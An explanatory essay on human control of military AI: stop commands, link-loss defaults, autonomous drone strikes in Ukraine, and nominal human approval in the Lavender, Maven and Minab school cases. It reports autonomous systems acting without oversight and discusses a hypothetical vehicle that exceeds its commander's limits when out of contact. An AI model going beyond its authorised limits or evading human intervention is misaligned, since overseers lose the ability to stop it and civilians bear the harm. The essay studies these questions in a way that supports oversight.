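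Stopping one drone may not save the target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. If such drones can also reassign targets among themselves, one may attack a target after the operator has called off another drone's attack on it. The stop command would then have to prevent every drone in the swarm from attacking that target.

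### Choices between "continue" and "shut down"

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to let a doubtful process run rather than use an emergency stop if restarting is slow and expensive. Some lorry drivers, by contrast, switch off an automatic braking system that reacts to merging cars, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes temporary interventions that change what an automated system is doing without shutting it down.

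Herrmann sorts these interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. The paper's examples come from parking, warehouses and smart homes, so the weapon commands in this table are an adaptation.

| Level | What the user does | Equivalent command for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process for a time, or until the situation changes | Hold fire and keep circling |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control | Divert the weapon |
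| 3 | Changes data or rules for the current process | Reclassify the truck as civilian |
| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Try a stricter threshold, in a simulator |
| 5 | Changes them for a future period | Narrow the area: no attacks in the town until morning |
| 6 | Influences several linked processes and watches for side effects | Pause all units |

With five seconds left, an operator only has time for a hold or a simple diversion. A diversion is safe only if it leads to empty ground. Sending the weapon to a second target starts a new attack, so somebody has to check that target as carefully as the first.

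Reclassifying the truck takes longer, but the effect is more lasting because the software stops suggesting it as a target to any operator. If the reclassification is wrong, a real troop carrier is hidden from all of them. Narrowing the area protects people whom nobody has seen yet, but also spares any real targets among them. Herrmann also wants systems to record interventions, so that frequent corrections of the same kind lead to a permanent fix. For example, if five operators in a week reclassify trucks with the same type of roof, the software needs changing.

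Pausing every unit is as quick as pausing one, but the consequences are harder to foresee because some units may be protecting soldiers from incoming missiles. Whether to stop one unit or all of them should depend on the source of the error. If a family climbs into a targeted truck, only the attack on that truck needs to stop. If the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, every drone with the same software may make the same mistake, so leaving the others running is risky. A command that pauses all attacks on vehicles but leaves missile defence active would avoid some of the danger of pausing every unit.

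Under Herrmann's proposal, interventions end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch the automation back on. This is sensible for a lorry's brakes but works badly for holding an attack. If the hold expires while the operator is busy with something else, the weapon strikes because nobody objected again, so the operator now has to veto the strike rather than approve it. A hold on an attack should end in an abort unless someone gives a new approval. Herrmann's rule may be better for a battery defending a city, since a forgotten hold leaves the city undefended.

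Herrmann also requires the interface to show when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control. In the second Patriot shoot-down, the director ended a hold without knowing it. A warning that a ready launcher would fire at once might have prevented the launch.

No one has tested the six levels. Herrmann derived them from a theory of how people plan their actions. He accepts that no complete intervention interface exists yet. Experiments are difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

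### What the weapon does when the link is lost

Commands to stop or redirect an attack need a working communications link, and armies jam each other's links. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses contact will abort, hold or continue.

When a weapon loses contact with its operator, aborting is the safest default for people near the target, but it lets an enemy defeat every attack with a jammer. Suppose jamming cuts off 100 weapons in flight, and 4 of their targets should no longer be attacked. Aborting prevents those 4 mistaken strikes but also 96 valid ones. An army that loses that many attacks will be strongly tempted to let its weapons continue.

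A weapon that loses its link can hold, circling until the link returns. This postpones the choice between aborting and continuing the attack, but meanwhile the target may drive away or the enemy may shoot the weapon down. If the link is still down when fuel runs low, the weapon has to abort or continue without it.

A weapon that continues its attack after losing its link remains useful under jamming, but nobody can correct it. The danger depends on what it goes on to do. It may finish an attack on a truck that an operator chose before the link failed. A person has at least looked at that truck, though a family that climbs in afterwards is in danger. Or the weapon may search for a target that no person has seen. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, forces in the war in Ukraine had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto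 targets that operators had already chosen.

A weapon's default response to losing contact can change during its flight. It could abort if it loses contact before an operator has confirmed a target, and continue if it loses contact in the last few seconds before hitting a confirmed target. This limits both the advantage an enemy gains from jamming and how long the target can change without anyone being able to respond.

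### Two attacks without a link

In two reported cases from the war in Ukraine, drones chose their final targets with no link to an operator.

The earlier attack reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, but became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking them without a connection or video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones flew over later, and the people reviewing the attack concluded it had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

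The account comes from one man in the drone business. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack. The deaths were also inferred from what the piloted drones found afterwards. With no video from the attack, nobody can check whether either soldier was wounded or trying to surrender, or whether anyone else was there. The article adds that weapons without a link may, in general, leave investigators no operator logs or footage.

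The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are much better documented. On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the city. *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* (prm.ua) gives the regional governor's first count as two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop.

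Several findings suggest that the drone was autonomous. It was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that such drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They think an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it would select a target such as a propane tank without human help.

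This evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. It is well established that a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. The drone probably found its final target by itself, but outsiders have not been able to examine it.

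According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, so the software may not have mistaken the victims for a target. An operator with a live video link might have steered past the building, or called off the attack on seeing people there. But somebody had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and a link would have helped the victims only if the operator had wanted to spare them.

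Both sides have gone further than these attacks. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets on their own, though nobody has reported deaths from them.

### Limits set before launch

If a weapon has no communication link, people can't stop it after launch and can control it only through what they decide beforehand. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) calls this prior control and counts both it and real-time control as parts of meaningful human control. For example, an army could restrict armed ground robots to open battlefields, not cities.

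Limits on time, area and target type reduce the chance that a weapon attacks the wrong person. Suppose civilians cross a stretch of road at random, on average once every two hours. A weapon active there for six hours has a 95% chance of encountering at least one crossing, compared with 8% if it is active for ten minutes. Also limiting the weapon to a quarter of the road would reduce the chance to about 2%, if crossings are spread evenly along the road. A limit on target type could then stop the weapon from attacking most of the civilians it does encounter, provided the software recognises that they are not targets.

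The crossing rate is the weak point, because planners may have measured it on a quiet day and the attack itself may send people running down that road.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes a formal way to set such limits. People cannot do careful moral reasoning at machine speed, so Devitt argues that commanders should do it earlier, when they have time. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

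An "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system while people cannot intervene. Before the operation, a commander would work through possible situations in simulations with lawyers and technical experts. The simulations would slow down systems that act too fast for people to follow and speed up those that do almost nothing for days. The commander would then sign the directive, which sets out what the system can do, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for what, and what the system must record. A commander who signs on the basis of partial or misleading information has not really authorised anything, just as a patient who lacks the facts has not given valid consent.

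Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, the model for this proposal, often fail to achieve what matters to patients because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt warns that armies should take this evidence seriously, but thinks machines may be easier to plan for, since designers can restrict them to a few functions and they will not depart from the authorised actions. Devitt argues only that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have such a directive, not that these weapons are justified.

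The two kinds of directive also differ because a patient accepts a risk to their own body, while a commander accepts one mostly on behalf of other people. Devitt replies that commanders also take a risk, because they may face legal responsibility and lasting guilt. That may make them more careful, but the family in the truck still hasn't agreed to the risk the commander accepted for them.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They argue that human control depends on communication links an enemy will attack, and that it gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems useful. Armies already have an alternative called "mission command", in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits, subordinates decide how to carry it out, and the commander remains accountable. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend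 this to machines that have been tested and certified for the task.

Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of a driverless vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to ask for guidance if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it wasn't delivered, and takes the detour immediately. The commander approves the detour partway through. They present the vehicle's response as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

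It seems right for an ambulance to exceed its limits when it loses contact, because waiting by a fallen tree could kill the patient. This is a poor model for a weapon, which might attack outside its permitted area, and a commander's later approval would not help the victims. Devitt's version is safer here because the machine has no authority to go beyond the directive. Armies that adopt the phrase "meaningful human command" should specify whether a limit still applies when nobody can be reached.

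Hepworth and colleagues also describe human control more narrowly than many of its supporters do. Article 36 and the ICRC already treat limits on area and duration as part of control, and Horowitz and Scharre count a pilot whose missile guides itself after launch as exercising control. The idea of command mostly adds clarity about who is responsible. Responsibility matters, but a commander can be fully responsible for an attack and have no means of stopping it.

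Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in the opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that operators can even be held responsible for an attack once an enemy has jammed their drone. Only the instructions from before launch can count against them, and those instructions name a category of target, not a specific victim. Some lawyers reply that whoever launches the weapon is responsible for what it does, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a court would struggle to convict a commander for deaths the commander neither saw nor foresaw.

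Castellanos-Jankiewicz's example, the Zaporizhzhia attack, does not fit this objection very well. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a city petrol station on a summer afternoon can foresee that people will be there. If Russia had wanted to prevent those deaths, a simple rule against attacking such places would have been enough, without any link.

The objection applies better to a carefully planned attack. A commander might pick an empty road at night, allow the weapon ten minutes and restrict it to military trucks, and a civilian could still walk into the area. The duty to cancel an attack continues until impact, but in this case nobody can carry it out. The commander could set the weapon beforehand to abort if its camera detects a possible civilian near the target. That would help when the software detects the person, but the publicly available detectors in the European test did poorly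 at finding people and vehicles.

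## When approval under pressure is control in name only

An operator can have a working abort command, a clear display and full authority to refuse, and still approve everything that appears on the screen. Critics of targeting software argue that this often happens, and that an army can then cite the approval as proof that a person was in control. Their argument has three steps:

1. A person controls an attack only if their decision depends on the merits of the case, so that they would have refused if the target had been wrong.
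2. Large numbers of recommendations, short deadlines, software whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and penalties for refusing can each remove that dependence.
3. Where that has happened, the approval is a formality, and the machine's recommendation in effect settles who gets attacked.

The first step is hard to dispute, because a decision that would be the same for any target adds nothing to the recommendation. Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which is a claim about how armies work in practice.

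High volume and speed leave reviewers too little time to check targets, as in the example of 40 recommendations an hour, and opaque software leaves them without the evidence they would check. The extra work of refusing a target gets less attention. Suppose a unit lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written explanation of every refusal, which takes ten minutes. A reviewer who refuses three targets in an hour spends half the hour writing while the queue grows. To avoid this, the reviewer might approve a target despite doubting it.

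In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts base their version of the argument on air defence. Armies have automated these systems for decades, and operators have gradually become passive supervisors. When the system makes a mistake, they have to overrule it within seconds, often without knowing how it classified the aircraft and without another source of information about the airspace. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in this position. Bode and Watts worry that states will come to regard such supervision as normal, and then as good enough for new weapons.

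The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more concerned that people who work inside a system built for speed and efficiency start to treat targets as data to process and lose the habit of asking whether an attack is right. Giving them more time for each target would not fully solve that problem.

Kahn and colleagues list the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo among those who fear that badly introduced software will turn decision-makers into passive recipients of its output. Kahn (2025) wants armies to adopt AI but shares part of this worry, writing in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security. Kahn's remedy is better training, testing and procedures.

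### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blaming the nearest operator may similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The proposed reprimand for the tactical director in the second Patriot shoot-down fits this pattern fairly well.

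If Elish is right, organisations have a reason to keep an approver who controls nothing. Without one, investigators would have to ask who bought the software, who set its limits and who decided how fast the unit should work.

Crootof (2026), a law professor, points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that a wartime act brings criminal liability only if someone acted wilfully, and that neither international nor domestic law offers victims a remedy for accidental harm. An officer could lose their career over a mistaken strike while the victims' families have no claim against anyone. Crootof proposes compensating harmed civilians, partly to give armies a reason to learn from their mistakes.

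### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal control concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that scores Palestinians by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. According to the Washington Post, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address and phone number could raise a person's score. Families who flee bombing also change addresses, so a war could make this evidence less reliable.

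In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They said that the program Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons for them or the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the target was male. Officers knew that the program made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

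If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though it was a list of possible targets, not of people the army attacked. Checking that a target is male would remove few of these errors. Suppose a list of 1,000 names contains 100 errors, ten of whom are women. Removing the ten women leaves 90 errors among 990 names, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.1%. Spending 20 minutes confirming that each target is male would not lower it further.

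The Israeli military describes a different process. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two accounts partly agree, since in both the software gathers information and does an initial analysis. They differ on whether anybody properly analysed the result before the strike. They could both be true, since the military's statement concerns what analysts must do and the officers described what some of them did.

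Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions made within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They cite a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which supports them on the time taken. It reported that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock.

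On other points the same investigation is closer to Abraham's account. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no confirmation at all. Another source said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work," and that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

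Israeli officers probably did not generally approve targets in 20 seconds, but some of their approvals were probably just a formality. Both investigations depend on anonymous sources and may share some of them. Neither gives how often reviewers rejected people whom Lavender had marked wrongly, or how often they rejected those it had marked correctly, and both figures are needed to judge how much the reviews achieved.

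An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye, as quoted in The Conversation, that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Whether it is feasible depends on the pace of the attacks. Working eight hours a day, 100 reviewers could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in about 46 days. If an army chose to attack everyone on the list within a week, its own deadline would make these reviews impossible.

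Several former officials told the Washington Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but "everything was treated as the same" by the time it reached senior officers. Even with more time, a commander who knew that Lavender was wrong one time in ten could not have applied that knowledge, because the report did not identify which targets came from Lavender.

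### How American forces used Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its role at a company conference in March, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises the speech. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike a target, then generated strike plans, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

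Maven also saves labour. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps that used it before 2026 needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. The larger staff was slow and expensive, but some of its members presumably noticed mistakes.

It is less clear how many targets in Iran the software proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Both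 accounts would be right if Maven mainly selected and ranked sites already on those lists. Its recommendations would then have repeated old human judgements, including the mistaken ones.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission reported that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Other estimates of the death toll go as high as 175.

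The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Bloomberg used accounts from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review to reconstruct how the school stayed on the target list. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the findings, but its headline overstates them because the officials named several causes.

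| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | New walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database |
| Before the war | The Pentagon cuts the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the region, from ten people to one |
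| 28 February 2026 | The strike on the school takes place during a day in which US forces hit more than 1,000 targets |

Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a school that anyone with an internet connection could have found.

The first reports mostly cleared the software. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays that account and adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command. Albergotti, whose sources also blamed human analysts, argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can compare many satellite images and search the internet.

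Bloomberg later reported that Maven had played a larger part. Its sources said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". If these accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not believe it was providing.

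Most of this is consistent. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it for years, Maven passed it on, and some of the people who should have caught it relied on Maven to do so. Nothing published so far suggests that an AI misidentified the school as a base from an image. Palantir has since added a function that searches for such inconsistencies, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. These checks may well catch the next outdated record, though staff could also come to trust them too much.

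Human review failed in Minab, and lack of time may not have been the main reason. The database listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A reviewer who saw only that record could not have told whether the building was a school or a base, so the approval could not have depended on which it was. Another hour with the same record would not have helped, but comparing old and new satellite photographs probably would have.

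Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally check such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request a detailed comparison of images if they notice something odd. But an outdated record can be consistent, in which case nothing looks odd. Civilian-harm specialists might have asked what else was on the site, but none assessed the site.

One terrible approval does not prove that reviewers approved the other targets without real scrutiny. The same reviewers may have removed other schools from the list that week. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many sites they refused, how long anyone spent on this one, whether anyone requested the image comparison, or whether Maven displayed the age of the record. An American official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit. But by late October 2026 the Pentagon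 had not published its findings or announced a date for doing so.

That month the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. The critics also accept that a person approves these attacks, but they doubt that the approval makes a difference.

### Sceptical soldiers

Experiments partly support the reply that soldiers do not simply obey machines. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software had supplied the intelligence. Shereshevsky, a researcher on the Israeli study, notes that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in targeting. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how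 to use and oversee it.

This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically defer to a computer, but the critique does not depend on that idea. A sceptical officer who has 20 seconds and no independent evidence can refuse more often, but is no better at telling wrong targets from right ones. The participants in the experiments also had no queue of other targets waiting. In Minab, people seem to have trusted Maven's output even though no one ordered them to believe it, and a survey of attitudes might not have predicted that.

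### Thresholds that commanders set

A stronger reply is that commanders are at fault, not the software or the person at the screen. In Gaza, commanders decided how much confirmation a Lavender score needed and how many civilian deaths to accept. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, puts the limit in the recent war at about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. The military says its assessments follow the law.

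One soldier described a rule of this kind for a campaign against about 50 buildings. Software estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that by the usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. A building that normally houses 40 people would pass with an estimated ten inside. The estimate also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died, and a clearer display would have changed neither the threshold nor the estimate.

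Crootof takes a similar view of the American case. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. The current leadership then ended most of that work. On this view, the same software would have killed fewer people in a more careful organisation.

The reply is mostly right about the cause, and this matters for fixing the problem because no display can restore a rule that requires two sources. But accepting the reply means accepting the critics' main point about the operator. If an order makes a high score and male sex sufficient for an attack, the person who applies it has nothing left to decide. The commander who issued the order controls the policy but has never considered the man whose house the army is about to bomb. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks partly to rule out this arrangement.

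The software can also influence what commanders choose. Permission to attack thousands of junior fighters is of little use until somebody can list them and find their homes. Some people who spoke to the Washington Post argued that automation had made the higher casualty limits possible because it could easily generate large numbers of low-level targets.

### Mistakes without machines

People made deadly targeting mistakes long before Maven. Crootof recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both, Crootof writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. If software makes fewer such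 mistakes, insisting on a slow human check could lead to more deaths. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made its people's work more accurate.

Armies have published little evidence for claims like this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the introduction of Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in the title does not prove that Maven caused the deaths, since an army that strikes more often will usually kill more civilians whatever method it uses. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by the Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures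 are a poor guide to the current system, but they show that the Pentagon was using Maven before it was as accurate as human analysts.

Mistakes can also increase as the error rate falls. If software cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5% but lets an army carry out 400 strikes in the time 100 used to take, mistaken strikes double from 10 to 20.

Statistics that compare human and machine error also deserve some caution, because experts still disagree about which of the two caused the Vincennes shoot-down. Crootof, unlike Kahn and colleagues, writes that the Aegis system labelled the airliner with the symbol for a fighter and that the crew deferred to the system.

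A machine's better performance can be a good reason to remove human control from a task. Kahn gives the example of an F/A-18 launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably than even an excellent pilot. The Navy's manual openly tells pilots to stay out of the loop and monitor the launch, and the Navy knows after every launch whether the aircraft is flying. An army often cannot find out whether a man it killed in his home was a militant, so it has a much weaker basis for trusting its software. Even if an army had such evidence, it could justify removing human control but not describing an idle approver as a form of it.

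### Lawful attacks without restraint

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany have a separate worry that would remain even if every approval were careful and correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and strike them all. Targeting software largely removes that last limit. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, described an even larger jump in Gaza, from 50 new targets a year to 100 a day.

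Proportionality does not prevent this, because reviewers weigh the harm and advantage of each attack separately. Suppose each attack can be expected to kill two civilians, and reviewers correctly judge that this is not excessive. 18,000 such attacks would kill about 36,000 civilians, even though no reviewer made a mistake or broke the law. Each reviewer decided whether a target was lawful, but nobody asked whether the army needed to attack so many.

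Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or allow strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" would be hard to define, and that a fixed limit could encourage the other side to hide its fighters among civilians.

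Supporters of the technology expect the opposite effect. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Washington Post that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten wars and reduce casualties. That is possible against an enemy with a limited number of launchers and depots, but less convincing when the target list consists of tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters. Shereshevsky describes the loss of restraint as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. Air forces flattened whole cities in the Second World War without software, so restraint depends on more than the ability to find targets.

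### When the critique holds

An approval is control in name only if at least one of these conditions is met:

- the operator has too little time for any check that could reveal the likely mistakes;
- the operator sees only the score or record behind the recommendation, so that a right target and a wrong one look the same;
- refusing is so much more costly than approving that the operator would approve a doubtful target anyway;
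- an order has already settled the answer for every target that passes a threshold.

The second condition can hold for some mistakes but not others. A reviewer with a live video feed may reliably notice that the software has labelled a tractor as a tank, but have no way to tell that an office building is now a clinic. Approval then gives the reviewer real control only over the first kind of mistake.

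None of the conditions applies to an analyst who spends several hours on a target, consults a source the software did not use, and can refuse without penalty. Some of the Israeli analysts who vetted Lavender's recommendations may have worked like this, while soldiers elsewhere in the same army checked only a target's sex before attacking. The critique therefore applies best to particular approvals, and it cannot show in advance that everyone who uses a given system has lost control.

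## What the rules require, and how control could be tested

Existing rules require some of the conditions for real control and leave others to each army's judgement. Hardly any specify how an outsider could check whether these conditions are met.

### The American directive

The United States has a detailed public rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January. It covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

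The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, calls that idea a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The word "appropriate" can apply both to a ship's gun that has seconds to hit a missile and to a planned strike on a building. Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls it "a flexible term". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The flexibility is probably unavoidable in a rule that covers so many weapons, but it makes a breach very hard to prove.

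The directive is more concrete about the interface. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for instance because it clearly indicates which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met this standard might have prevented the second Patriot shoot-down, in which the director did not realise that a ready launcher would fire by itself. But an operator can know the system's status and still not know whether the target is a school. The directive does not require the display to show how often the system is wrong, how old its data are or what would change its assessment.

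The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so targeting software like Maven may fall outside it. Draft legislation in the House of Representatives would fill that gap. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

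New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description, although the aircraft it shot down had people in them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

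The directive may soon change. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered an update, and he worried that rushing it might cut testing or weaken human judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September.

Congress may also write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate's armed services committee finished on 10 June. Under the draft, weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for taking manual control, and adequate monitoring data. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records would help investigators after an attack like the one in Minab, where it is still unclear what Maven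 displayed. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like.

### International promises

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding American initiative of 2023, says endorsing states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". States should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The West Point results are some evidence that training helps, but a well-trained reviewer who has only an outdated record and 20 seconds still cannot find the mistake.

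British policy relies on context too. According to a comparison of several countries' wording on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the November 2024 version of Britain's military rulebook on AI requires "appropriate human oversight". In a broader policy document, Britain promises "meaningful human control" but adds that it comes "through context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has adopted the campaigners' phrase without settling the question Article 36 raised about it in 2013.

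Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants binding limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and a way to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

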